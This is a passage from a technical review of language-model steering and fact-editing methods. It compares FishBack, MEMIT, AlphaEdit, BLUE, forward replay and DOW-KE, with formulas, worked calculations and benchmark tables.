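*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also edits only one layer, so the question of coordination doesn't arise. It calculates the edit rather than training a vector, finding the small edit that achieves a given change in a concept with the least change to the model's other predictions.

Let $J$ be the Jacobian from the edited layer to the final activation. A last matrix turns that activation into a score for every token, using one row per token. Let $H$ be the covariance of those rows, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives the tokens. For a small edit $\delta$, the change in the predicted distribution, measured by KL divergence, is approximately

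$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} G\,\delta, \qquad G = J^{\top} H J.$$

The earlier formula for downstream error used $J^{\top}J$. Adding $H$ gives more weight to changes in the final activation that affect the prediction. Wang and colleagues call $G$ the pullback Fisher metric because it carries a measure of distance at the output back to the edited layer.

The method also needs a direction $\beta$ in the final activation that represents the concept, such as the difference between "run" and "runs." An edit changes the concept's score by about $q^{\top}\delta$, where $q = J^{\top}\beta$. Requiring this to equal $\rho$ and minimizing the change in the prediction gives

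$$\delta^{*} = \frac{\rho}{q^{\top} G^{\dagger} q}\, G^{\dagger} q,$$

where $G^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, a version of the inverse that exists even when $G$ has no ordinary one. Suppose $q = (1, 1)$, $\rho = 1$, and a step along the second coordinate costs 100 times as much as a step along the first. Following $q$ directly gives the edit $(0.5, 0.5)$, with a cost of 12.6. The formula gives roughly $(0.99, 0.01)$, which changes the concept just as much at a cost of 0.5.

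Wang and colleagues tested three verb changes ("run" to "runs," "running" or "ran") in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. They steered each context until the new form had 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the probability shared by the two forms, then measured how much the distribution over all other tokens had changed. The table shows the median ratio of each method's off-target change to FishBack's at the same effect, for all four tested layers of GPT-2 and the early and middle layers of the larger models:

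| Method | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| ActAdd | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| ITI | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| ReFT | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Representation Surgery | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| FishBack without the metric | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best of the five other methods in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

Most of the rival methods apply one fixed direction, while FishBack calculates a new direction for every context and updates it as it steers. The version without the metric is a fairer comparison, since it also adapts to each context but follows $q$ alone. Compared with this version, the metric reduced off-target change by a median of 23% in GPT-2, 44% in Llama and 59% in Qwen. Even the version without the metric uses information from later layers, because $q$ comes from passing a gradient back from the output, so it is not a local fit.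 The ablation therefore measures how much accounting for side effects improves such an edit.

Another test replaced $G$ with $H$ alone, which ignores how the intervening layers transform an edit. At matched effect, this produced 1.35 to 2.72 times as much off-target change as FishBack in GPT-2 and 1.41 to 3.56 times as much in Qwen. Too few cases in Llama reached all the targets for a clear result. Accounting for the intervening layers evidently reduces off-target change, but the extra change from ignoring them generally grew toward the output, even though fewer layers remain there to distort the edit. Wang and colleagues have no explanation for this.

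In the two larger models, the metric's benefit had largely disappeared about three-quarters of the way through the layers. At that depth, $G$ treats directions more evenly than it does at early layers, so correcting for its unevenness helps less. In GPT-2, $G$ remains very uneven at every tested layer, and the benefit persists.

The ratios cover only cases in which both methods reached the target. In Qwen3-8B, FishBack reached 68% to 75% of targets depending on the layer, and the version without the metric reached only 23% to 36%, so the 59% reduction applies to a minority of cases. FishBack departs from the formula by fixing how much of each step points along $q$, because the exact solution can make progress too slowly. The experiments measure only the next token after a change in verb form, so they don't show whether the method would preserve the quality of a long answer while steering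 something as broad as toxicity.

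## Why do fact edits spread over several layers miss their target?

Researchers can examine local fitting more closely in fact editing than in steering, because methods that spread an edit over several layers assign each layer a definite share of a target. Researchers can then measure how much of its share each layer's edit produces and how much of that reaches the target layer. In Llama-3-8B, about a third of the intended change is still missing after the last layer's edit.

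### The feed-forward block as a memory

These methods build on a view that *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) introduced. The first matrix of a feed-forward block compares the input with many stored vectors, called keys. The second matrix holds a vector for each key, called its value, and adds up these values in proportion to how well their keys match the input. The paper conjectures that each key detects a pattern in the text and that its value represents the words likely to follow.

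In this account, each hidden neuron holds one memory. Meng and colleagues instead treated the whole second matrix, $W$, as one lookup table for all facts, with the hidden activations at the subject's last token as the key. If the columns of $K$ and $V$ hold all the keys and their values, then $WK \approx V$. The match is approximate because there are generally more keys than a matrix of this size can map exactly to their values. Changing the value for one key therefore tends to change the values for similar keys.

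Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find out which layers matter for recalling facts. They ran GPT-2 XL on a factual prompt, ran it again with noise added to the subject's tokens, and then restored one internal activation at a time to its original value. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activation at layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring a feed-forward output recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring an attention output only 1.6. Locate-then-edit methods choose layers in this way, compute a target activation, and then solve for weights that produce it.

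### From ROME to MEMIT

ROME's formula makes a single layer produce its target activation, known as the anchor target, exactly. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, wanted to store thousands of facts at once and replaced the exact match with a compromise. Their method, MEMIT, changes a layer's weights by

$$\Delta = R K^{\top} \left(\lambda C + K K^{\top}\right)^{-1}.$$

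Here the columns of $K$ are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of $R$, called residuals, are the desired changes to the layer's output. The matrix $C$ is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over ordinary keys, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the update preserves the outputs for those keys.

The cost of the compromise is easiest to see with one fact, where the formula simplifies to

$$\Delta = \frac{r\,k^{\top} C^{-1}}{\lambda + q}, \qquad q = k^{\top} C^{-1} k.$$

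ROME's update is the same expression without $\lambda$. So for the same residual $r$ at the same layer, MEMIT's update is ROME's multiplied by $q/(\lambda + q)$, and the layer produces only that fraction of $r$, which is half when $q = \lambda$.

A rough estimate suggests that a key should receive about half of its residual. Averaged over ordinary keys, $q$ equals the number of entries in a key, which is 16,384 in GPT-J. Meng and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 15,000 for that model, so a key with the average $q$ would receive 16,384/31,384, or 52%, of its residual. The keys of edited subjects may not be average, but the formula doesn't require the fraction to be close to 1.

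Facts in the same batch also interfere with each other. Suppose two facts would each receive half of their residual if edited alone, and their keys overlap so that $k_1^{\top}C^{-1}k_2$ is half of $q$. The formula then gives each fact 47% of its own residual plus 13% of the other's.

MEMIT compensates for these losses by editing several layers, which are layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. Its procedure is as follows:

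1. For each fact, gradient descent finds an anchor target $z$ for the residual stream at the last of the chosen layers. The search uses several random prefixes so that the target works in different contexts.
2. Starting with the earliest layer, MEMIT runs the model, collects the keys at that layer and measures how far the activation $h_L$ at the last edited layer is from $z$.
3. It assigns the layer a share of this gap, computes $\Delta$ from the formula and changes the weights.
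4. It runs the edited model again and repeats steps 2 and 3 at the next layer.

With $L$ edited layers, the share for the $j$-th is

$$r_j = \frac{z - h_L}{L - j + 1}.$$

Five layers therefore receive a fifth, a quarter, a third, a half and finally all of whatever gap remains at the time.

MEMIT fits its updates sequentially with local objectives, since each weight change fits only the share of the gap assigned to its layer. Meng and colleagues do state a joint objective, which is to choose all the updates together to minimize $\sum_i \|z_i - \hat h_{L,i}\|^2$, where $\hat h_{L,i}$ is the activation that the fully edited model produces for fact $i$. A single pass from the first layer to the last doesn't solve that problem, because MEMIT never revises an early update to account for what later layers do to it. Recomputing the gap at each layer prevents double counting, so MEMIT tends to fall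 short of its target, whereas independently fitted steering maps can overshoot theirs.

### AlphaEdit's constraint

MEMIT protects old facts less well after many successive batches of edits. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) therefore restricts each update to input directions in which ordinary keys have only small components. It collects keys from 100,000 facts in a matrix $K_0$ and keeps only the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^{\top}$ with eigenvalues below 0.01. A matrix $P$ projects onto these directions, and the update acts only on the projected key $Pk$. If the kept eigenvalues were exactly zero, the outputs for the keys in $K_0$ would not change at all.

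With this guarantee in place, AlphaEdit can drop the term that protects old outputs. But it adds a penalty on the size of the update, which has a similar cost. For one fact and no earlier edits, its formula delivers

$$\frac{\|Pk\|^2}{1 + \|Pk\|^2}$$

of the residual. Projection shortens the key, and a shorter key means a smaller fraction. A projected key of length 1 receives half.

AlphaEdit's constraint helps considerably in long sequences of edits. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, Fang and colleagues measured 98.9% efficacy and 67.9% specificity for AlphaEdit, compared with 65.7% and 51.6% for MEMIT. But AlphaEdit divides the gap among the layers as MEMIT does, so it can miss its anchor target for the same reasons.

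### Two conditions for reaching the target

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DOW-KE*, give two conditions under which the layers together reach the anchor target. Each layer must deliver its full share for the edited key, and the share must arrive at the last edited layer unchanged, without interference from other facts in the batch. If both hold, five layers leave

$$\tfrac{4}{5} \times \tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 = 0$$

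of the original gap.

Chen and colleagues tested both conditions by using AlphaEdit to edit layers 4 to 8 of Llama-3-8B with facts from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs true statements with false answers for an editor to insert. To check delivery, they measured how much of each layer's change pointed along its assigned share, and found about half the required amount at each layer. To check transport, they compared each share's direction when it entered the residual stream with its direction at layer 8. The cosine similarity fell with distance, and they plotted it beside a guide curve that drops by a factor of 0.73 per layer. The closure gap, the share of the intended change still missing after the last edit, was about 0.33.

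Half delivery would leave most of this gap even if transport were perfect. The first of five layers is assigned a fifth of the gap and closes a tenth, which leaves 0.9. The second is assigned a quarter of the rest and closes an eighth, and so on:

$$0.9 \times 0.875 \times 0.833 \times 0.75 \times 0.5 \approx 0.25.$$

Adding layers to such a scheme reduces the gap only slowly. One layer would leave a gap of 0.5, two would leave 0.38, three 0.31, and twenty 0.13. When Chen and colleagues edited one, two, three and five layers of Llama-3-8B, the gap shrank in the same way with each increase but never closed.

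The last layer's share of the edit is everything that remains, and no other layer stands between it and the target. If it delivered that share in full, the gap would be zero no matter how badly the earlier layers had done. The gap therefore remains because the last layer delivers only part of its share, and losses in transit matter because they leave that layer with more to deliver.

### Why the shares change direction

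MEMIT computes the direction of the gap at the last edited layer and uses it at every earlier layer as well. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*, asked when this should work. By the first-order rule, a small change $\delta$ at an earlier layer arrives as $J\delta$, where $J$ is the product of the Jacobians in between. It keeps its direction only if

$$J\delta = \beta\,\delta \quad \text{for some } \beta > 0,$$

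which makes $\delta$ an eigenvector of $J$. There is little reason to expect this. The direction of $\delta$ depends on the layers before the anchor, which produce the current activation, and on the layers after it, which determine the target. The matrix $J$ depends only on the layers between the edit and the anchor.

A much weaker condition is enough for $\delta$ to make some progress. Split $J$ into a symmetric part $S = (J + J^{\top})/2$ and an antisymmetric part $A = (J - J^{\top})/2$. For any vector, $\delta^{\top} A\,\delta = 0$, so

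$$\delta^{\top} J\,\delta = \delta^{\top} S\,\delta.$$

If $S$ is positive definite, this number is positive for every nonzero $\delta$, so the change keeps some component in its original direction when it arrives. For example, suppose $J$ rotates a plane by 70 degrees. The rotation alters every direction, so the eigenvector condition fails for every $\delta$. But $S$ is positive definite, because it equals the identity matrix times $\cos 70^\circ \approx 0.34$, so every change still moves the activation slightly towards the target.

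Liu and colleagues then edited 2,000 CounterFact facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct with MEMIT and measured the cosine similarity between each layer's change and its effect at layer 8:

| Edited layer | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Equivalent angle | 70° | 66° | 57° | 44° | 0° |

The guide curve of Chen and colleagues gives 0.28, 0.39, 0.53, 0.73 and 1.00 for the same layers, so two groups using different editing methods found a similar loss of direction. The positive averages fit the weaker condition but don't establish that $S$ is positive definite, because positive definiteness must hold for all directions and MEMIT uses only a few. Liu and colleagues also warn that rotation tends to build up with depth, so the condition is less likely to hold when edits span more layers.

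### How the gap closes layer by layer

In the same setting, Liu and colleagues recorded how much of the original gap remained after each layer's edit. Their measurements make it possible to check whether half delivery and the loss of direction together account for the result. Suppose a layer closes in on the target by a step whose length is a fraction $a$ of the remaining gap, and the step arrives with cosine $c$ to the gap. The fraction of the gap that remains is then

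$$\sqrt{1 - 2ac + a^2}.$$

With half delivery, $a$ is 0.1 at layer 4, then 0.125, 0.167, 0.25 and 0.5. The third row of the table combines these values with the measured cosines and assumes that steps keep their length in transit:

| Gap remaining after editing | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Half delivery, perfect transport | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
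| Half delivery, measured loss of direction | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| MEMIT, measured | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| MEMIT without dividing the gap, measured | 1.19 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Layer 8 only, measured | – | – | – | – | 0.55 |

The calculation comes close to the measured values at every layer. The run that edited only layer 8 supports the half-delivery assumption, since it involved no transport and still left 0.55 of the gap. In the ordinary MEMIT run, layers 4 and 5 together closed only 9% of the gap, while layer 8 closed 33%, more than the other four layers combined. In practice, the last layer or two make most of the edit, even though it appears to be divided evenly among the layers.

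Dividing the gap by the number of remaining layers seems wasteful because the early layers contribute so little. When Liu and colleagues assigned each layer the whole remaining gap instead, the final gap fell to 0.23, but the edit to layer 4 moved the activation farther from its target than it had been at the start. By the formula above, a step shrinks the gap only if $a$ is less than $2c$, which is 0.68 at layer 4. Even the best step there, with $a = c = 0.34$, would leave 0.94 of the gap, so no step size could make an edit in this direction very useful.

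In the undivided run, layer 4 delivered half of the whole gap, so $a = 0.5$, which is below the limit of 0.68 and should have reduced the gap slightly. To produce the measured 1.19, the step would have to be about twice as long on arrival as it was when layer 4 delivered it. Chen and colleagues describe shares as attenuating on their way to the anchor, but their cosine measures only direction, and this result suggests that the shares grow as they turn. This would happen if blocks responded roughly at right angles to a change.

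Edits were more successful when the gap was smaller. On CounterFact, editing layer 8 alone gave the exact new answer on 59.7% of edited prompts and 21.0% of rephrasings. The five-layer version of MEMIT raised these figures to 94.3% and 48.0%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gap, because editing earlier layers also changes what later blocks compute from the subject.

### Earlier evidence against dividing the gap

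Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, had already argued that the shares assigned to early layers are poor targets. In Llama-3-8B, GPT-J and GPT2-XL, they added a layer's share directly to the output of its feed-forward block instead of changing weights, so the full share was delivered. They defined the share's contribution score as the resulting increase in the probability of the new answer.

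The last layer's share scored close to 1, but the shares at all other layers scored below 0.7, and the share at the first edited layer scored below 0.1 in all three models. When Li and colleagues ran a separate gradient search for a target at each layer, every target scored close to 1.

The scores exaggerate the difference, because each share had to produce the edit alone. The first of five layers adds only a fifth of the full residual, and MEMIT relies on the others for the rest. A low score could therefore mean that the share points in the wrong direction or just that it is small. The same problem affects the comparison of real single-layer edits, in which the separately computed targets gave more than three times the efficacy of the shares.

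Li and colleagues also found that the shares were less similar to the separately computed targets in layers farther from the last layer. This is weaker evidence against the shares than it seems because, as Liu and colleagues point out, many different activations can produce the same answer. A share can therefore differ from the one target a gradient search happens to find and still be useful.

### The bound on the weight error

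To explain the pattern, Li and colleagues prove a bound on the error in a layer's weight change. Let $R_L$ be the full residual at the last edited layer and $R_j^*$ the separately computed residual at layer $j$. The weight change is a residual times the matrix $Q = K^{\top}(\lambda C + KK^{\top})^{-1}$, so dividing the gap leads to an error of at most

$$\|\Delta_j^* - \Delta_j\| \le \Big( \|R_j^* - R_L\| + (L - j)\,\|R_L\| \Big) \|Q\|.$$

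The right-hand side grows with the distance $L - j$ from the last layer. According to Li and colleagues, it also grows with the number of facts in the batch, because the norms of the residuals and of $Q$ increase. They caution that "a growing upper bound does not necessarily imply an increase in error." A lower bound would be more informative, but the one they derive can be zero.

Most of the bound's growth with distance from layer $L$ comes from an unnecessary last step in the proof, which replaces the factor $(L-j)/(L-j+1)$ with the larger $L - j$. With five layers, the original factor rises from 0.5 at the second-to-last layer to 0.8 at the first, and it can never reach 1. The published factor rises from 1 to 4 over the same layers. The other term, $\|R_j^* - R_L\|$, does grow with distance in the paper's measurements, which is better evidence that the direction of the gap becomes a poor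 guide at earlier layers.

The definition of error is also questionable because it treats $R_j^*$, which is meant to achieve the entire edit at layer $j$, as the correct residual. If the correct direction were the same at every layer and transport were perfect, dividing the gap among the layers would be exactly right, but the definition would still count four-fifths of the residual at the first layer as error.

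A companion result covers successive batches of edits. Li and colleagues conclude from it that the error increases with the number of batches, because the matrix formed from the keys of earlier edits keeps growing. But this matrix appears inside an inverse, so its growth normally makes $Q$ smaller. If keys were single numbers, $Q$ would be $k/(k_p^2 + k_0^2 + k^2)$, which falls as the earlier key $k_p$ grows.

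Li and colleagues compared ordinary editing methods with versions that use separately computed targets. The difference in editing scores generally widened as batches grew from 500 to 10,000 facts. This is consistent with a growing weight error, but they did not measure that error directly.

### Why a larger update does not help

If an edit delivers only part of the intended change, multiplying all the updates by a constant seems a natural fix. In the example with half delivery and perfect transport, the five layers close 75% of the gap, so making every update a third larger would close the rest.

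The trouble is that a larger update also has a larger effect on every other key. In the one-fact formula, the output for another subject with key $k'$ changes by

$$r\,\frac{k^{\top} C^{-1} k'}{\lambda + q}, \qquad \text{compared with} \quad r\,\frac{q}{\lambda + q}$$

for the edited subject. The ratio between the two is $k^{\top}C^{-1}k'/q$, which no rescaling can alter. If it equals 0.2, an edit that delivers half the residual shifts the other subject by 10% of $r$, and an edit that delivers all of it shifts the other subject by 20%. The ratio doesn't depend on $\lambda$ either, so for a single fact at a single layer, lowering $\lambda$ is just another way to enlarge the update.

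Chen and colleagues found that larger scaling factors raised efficacy and generalization but lowered specificity. The combined score peaked at 86.89 with a factor of 0.9. Meng and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied $\lambda$ for MEMIT. Higher values improved specificity and fluency but reduced efficacy and generalization, and the combined score was best when $\lambda$ was around 10,000.

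ROME, which delivers the full residual, also fits this pattern. Gupta and colleagues edited one fact at a time at a single layer, so ROME and MEMIT differed only in how strictly they enforced the target. In Llama-2-7b, ROME succeeded on 96.7% of rephrasings and MEMIT on 91.7%, but MEMIT had slightly better specificity (82.8% against 80.8%). In GPT2-XL and GPT-J the two were almost identical. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes a longer test in which GPT-J received edits one after another. ROME achieved 100% efficacy until the model broke down, while MEMIT stayed below 100%, but ROME forgot almost three times as many of the earlier edits.

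The best scaling factor was below 1, even though shrinking the updates should widen the closure gap. Chen and colleagues note that existing methods set anchor targets stronger than necessary to leave a margin for losses, so the edit may not have needed all of the missing change. AlphaEdit's efficacy of 98.9% on the same model and dataset also suggests this, although efficacy is a lenient test. Its weakest score there is specificity, which fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9%, and a larger update would probably lower it further.

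## Do better layer targets or end-to-end training repair fact edits?

Enlarging an update doesn't repair an edit whose layer targets point in poor directions, so researchers have tried changing the targets. BLUE and forward replay keep MEMIT's local formula but give it better targets. DOW-KE and LOKI drop the target activation and fit the weights directly to the model's answer.

### Separate targets at two layers

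Li and colleagues had found that a gradient search at any one of the chosen layers yields a target that produces the new answer almost every time. Searching at every layer is slow, so they checked how many searches an edit needs. They went from the first layer to the last, finding a target, editing the layer and moving on, and stopped each search once the loss on the new answer fell below 0.05. The searches took this many steps on average:

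| Model and layers | 1st layer | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, 13–17 | 16.37 | 8.43 | 1.71 | 0.32 | 0.10 | – |
| GPT-J, 3–8 | 10.47 | 1.68 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B, 4–8 | 25.0 | 11.10 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 | – |

After two edited layers, the model usually gave the new answer already, and a third search had almost nothing left to do.

BLUE (Boundary Layer Update) therefore edits only two layers and computes a target at each. It uses the first of the chosen layers because the divided shares are worst there, and the last because existing methods already compute a target there. The step counts, however, come from editing the first two layers. An ablation over 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B supports the choice of first and last, with layers 4 and 8 working best for all four editing methods that Li and colleagues tried. Like ROME, BLUE is still a local fit,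 because each weight change fits only its target.

In the main experiment, the models received 2,000 facts in 20 successive batches of 100. These are the CounterFact scores without and with BLUE:

| Model and editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 65.65 → 99.57 | 64.65 → 94.13 | 51.56 → 83.77 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit | 98.90 → 99.93 | 94.22 → 97.25 | 67.88 → 75.24 |
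| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.55 → 99.70 | 95.50 → 96.90 | 63.64 → 74.61 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.75 → 99.77 | 96.38 → 97.13 | 75.48 → 75.23 |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 94.70 → 98.27 | 85.82 → 88.67 | 60.50 → 67.13 |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 99.50 → 99.40 | 93.95 → 96.00 | 66.39 → 76.63 |

The BLUE scores in the first row may be wrong. An appendix to the paper lists the same three scores for PMET, a different editor, so one of the two entries is probably a copying error. The scores are plausible for MEMIT, which reached 99.28, 93.83 and 79.34 with BLUE when it stored 10,000 facts in a single batch.

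Li and colleagues report an average improvement of 35.59% over twelve combinations of editor and model. Most of that improvement comes from editors that had broken down. On Llama-3-8B, the average gain was 130% for MEMIT and 145% for a related method, PRUNE. AlphaEdit gained 2.5%, 0.03% and 4.0% on the three models. The BLUE version of AlphaEdit also changed one of AlphaEdit's settings.

Editing in sequence contributes heavily to MEMIT's breakdown on Llama-3-8B. Without BLUE, its efficacy was 93.53% for 10,000 facts edited in one batch but 65.65% for 2,000 facts edited in twenty batches. BLUE changes two layers per batch instead of five, which might slow the accumulation of damage regardless of how good its targets are. Separating the effect of changing fewer layers from the effect of the targets would require comparing BLUE with an edit that splits the gap across only layers 4 and 8.

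With 10,000 facts in a single batch, the benefit is less clear. BLUE raised MEMIT's generalization from 74.12 to 93.83 on Llama-3-8B and from 87.14 to 97.40 on GPT-J. Specificity fell from 84.18 to 79.34 on Llama-3-8B and from 74.05 to 64.92 on GPT-J, much as it does when an editor makes larger updates. The harmonic mean of the three scores rose from 83.2 to 90.0 on Llama-3-8B but fell from 85.4 to 84.0 on GPT-J.

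After 3,000 edits with ordinary MEMIT, Llama-3-8B had lost nearly all of its ability on six language tasks, while adding BLUE to MEMIT preserved that ability well. When the edits were long passages instead of single facts, adding BLUE to MEMIT raised the overlap between the model's answers to reworded questions and the target text from 80.8 to 84.7.

### One target, replayed forward

Many different activations can produce the same answer, so two separate searches may find targets that don't fit together. Liu and colleagues raise this objection to BLUE. (It has less force if the second search runs on the model after the first edit, as the searches in the step-count experiment did.) Their alternative, forward replay, needs only one search:

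1. Gradient descent finds a target activation at the first edited layer, at the subject's last token.
2. The network runs forward with this target in place. The activations it produces at the same token become the targets for the later edited layers.
3. MEMIT's formula edits the layers from first to last, and each layer tries to close the whole gap to its own target.

If the first edit reached its target exactly, the later layers would reach theirs without any change to their weights. In practice the first edit falls short, and each later layer makes another attempt, in a direction suited to its depth. Here is the share of the gap that remained in Llama-3-8B, in the setting where ordinary MEMIT left 36%:

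| Gap remaining after editing | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward replay | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Chen and colleagues argue against better targets, but these numbers weaken their argument. They found that even with forward-replay targets, each layer delivers only about half of its assigned change, and they conclude that better targets can't repair this loss. That is right for a single layer, but if five layers each halve the remaining gap, only 3% of the original gap is left. Delivering only half does far more damage when each layer attempts just a fraction of the gap.

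Liu and colleagues stored 2,000 facts in one batch. They tested two datasets: a version of CounterFact and ZsRE, a set of factual questions with rewordings. Their efficacy and generalization scores require the exact answer in freely generated text. Specificity below is how often the edited model's top prediction on other prompts matches the original model's. Each cell gives the three scores in that order:

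| Model and dataset | MEMIT | MEMIT with BLUE | MEMIT with forward replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, CounterFact | 94.3 / 48.0 / 77.5 | 96.9 / 60.1 / 81.0 | 99.8 / 61.0 / 82.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, ZsRE | 82.0 / 72.6 / 45.3 | 85.6 / 78.2 / 66.7 | 93.0 / 84.3 / 75.6 |
| GPT2-XL, CounterFact | 79.7 / 45.3 / 63.5 | 82.6 / 47.2 / 67.7 | 98.4 / 60.2 / 66.9 |
| GPT2-XL, ZsRE | 65.8 / 56.7 / 70.6 | 67.8 / 60.1 / 77.4 | 84.6 / 69.8 / 91.5 |
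| GPT-J, CounterFact | 99.2 / 61.9 / 75.0 | 99.1 / 69.2 / 78.0 | 99.4 / 65.7 / 78.4 |
| GPT-J, ZsRE | 98.1 / 90.1 / 99.3 | 98.2 / 92.6 / 100.0 | 98.8 / 92.2 / 100.0 |

Forward replay improved on MEMIT in every row and beat BLUE by a wide margin on GPT2-XL, though BLUE generalized better on GPT-J. In the first row, forward replay closed 97% of the gap and inserted nearly every fact, but the model still missed 39% of the rephrasings, so those failures can't be due to an edit that stops short of its target.

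### Why a second test of forward replay came out worse

Chen and colleagues ran forward replay themselves, on 2,000 facts in 20 successive batches, and got much weaker results. They ranked methods by the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and specificity. On CounterFact, forward replay scored 84.95 on Llama-3-8B, about level with AlphaEdit (84.61). It scored well below AlphaEdit on GPT-J (80.70 against 89.23) and GPT2-XL (77.96 against 83.90).

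The most obvious difference is the sequence of batches. Forward replay closes 63% of the gap at the first edited layer, so successive batches may make their largest changes to the same matrix. Liu and colleagues themselves describe this concentration in early layers as a limitation. A single-batch test can't show whether this concentration does cumulative harm.

The right baseline also depends on which editor supplied the weight formula, and Chen and colleagues don't name it in their results table. If it was MEMIT, as in the original method, the baseline scores are 59.89 on Llama-3-8B, 82.57 on GPT-J and 77.44 on GPT2-XL. Forward replay would then have helped a lot on Llama-3-8B and made little difference on the other two models.

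The metrics also differ. For CounterFact, Chen and colleagues use AlphaEdit's metrics, which only compare the probabilities of the old and new answers. The two sets of results are compatible if forward replay works well within a batch but offers little protection from one batch to the next. Running both protocols with the same code and metrics would settle whether this is the case.

### Training the weights on the answer

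DOW-KE, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, starts from the observation that MEMIT's weight change is a product of two matrices:

$$\Delta = RB, \qquad B = K^{\top}\left(\lambda C + KK^{\top}\right)^{-1}.$$

For a key $k$, $Bk$ gives one weight per fact, and the layer adds the facts' residuals, which are the columns of $R$, scaled by those weights. So $B$ determines which inputs trigger an edit, and the anchor target affects only $R$, which determines what the edit writes.

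DOW-KE keeps a version of $B$ fixed and replaces $R$ at each edited layer $\ell$ with a matrix $A^\ell$ that it trains:

$$\Delta^\ell = P_{\text{out}}^\ell A^\ell B^\ell.$$

It trains the matrices at all layers together to minimize a weighted sum of two losses,

$$E(\Delta) + \mu\, D(\Delta),$$

both measured on the model with every update in place. The first, $E$, is the negative log-probability of the new answers, averaged over facts and random prefixes. The second, $D$, penalizes changes in what the model predicts about the kind of thing each subject is, and $\mu$ sets its weight. MEMIT uses the same two losses to find its anchor target, but DOW-KE measures them on the edited model. If a layer delivers too little, or later layers turn its contribution, the loss rises and training can respond.

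With 100 facts in Llama-3-8B, each $A^\ell$ has 4,096 × 100 entries, 0.7% as many as the weight matrix it helps change.

Three devices protect other facts. The first is in $B^\ell$. DOW-KE takes the main directions of ordinary keys, enough of them to cover a share $\tau$ of the keys' total squared size, and makes $B^\ell$ ignore them. If $k$ lies entirely within these directions, then $B^\ell k = 0$ and

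$$\Delta^\ell k = P_{\text{out}}^\ell A^\ell B^\ell k = 0$$

for any $A^\ell$. Training can't trade this protection away, as it could with a penalty, but the part of a key that lies outside the protected directions can still trigger the edit. The second device, $P_{\text{out}}^\ell$, applies the same idea to outputs and stops the layer from writing along directions that unrelated facts use. The third affects only training. At tokens before the end of the subject's name, the update acts as usual but sends no direct gradient to $A^\ell$, because the model can't yet know which subject the prompt is about.

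If $B^\ell$ is fixed, training can't make an edit respond to inputs that $B^\ell$ doesn't respond to. *ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) shows that this problem can be serious in an editor that gives each fact a trained gate at one layer. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gate opening averaged 0.860 for the original requests and 0.057 for rephrasings. The edit hardly acts on those rephrasings, so a better choice of what to write would not help much with them.

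### How DOW-KE compares with local solves

The table gives combined scores after 2,000 facts in 20 batches. Chen and colleagues copied the MEMIT, AlphaEdit and BLUE results from earlier papers:

| Model and dataset | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | AlphaEdit with BLUE | Forward replay | DOW-KE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, CounterFact | 59.89 | 84.61 | 89.34 | 84.95 | 90.79 |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 82.57 | 89.23 | 89.26 | 80.70 | 90.93 |
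| GPT2-XL, CounterFact | 77.44 | 83.90 | 89.48 | 77.96 | 87.66 |
| Llama-3-8B, ZsRE | 26.10 | 57.38 | 57.00 | 56.58 | 60.26 |
| GPT-J, ZsRE | 55.02 | 53.78 | 54.21 | 52.66 | 61.09 |
| GPT2-XL, ZsRE | 46.53 | 49.34 | 49.96 | 34.66 | 54.44 |

DOW-KE came first in five of the six settings. The exception was GPT2-XL with CounterFact, where it scored 87.66 and BLUE scored 89.48. DOW-KE generalized slightly better there (97.25 against 96.00), but its specificity was lower (71.86 against 76.63).

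Local solves can recover much of the improvement, at least on CounterFact. On Llama-3-8B, BLUE improves on AlphaEdit by 4.7 points, compared with 6.2 for DOW-KE, and on GPT2-XL it gains more than DOW-KE does. But BLUE barely improves on AlphaEdit on GPT-J and throughout ZsRE.

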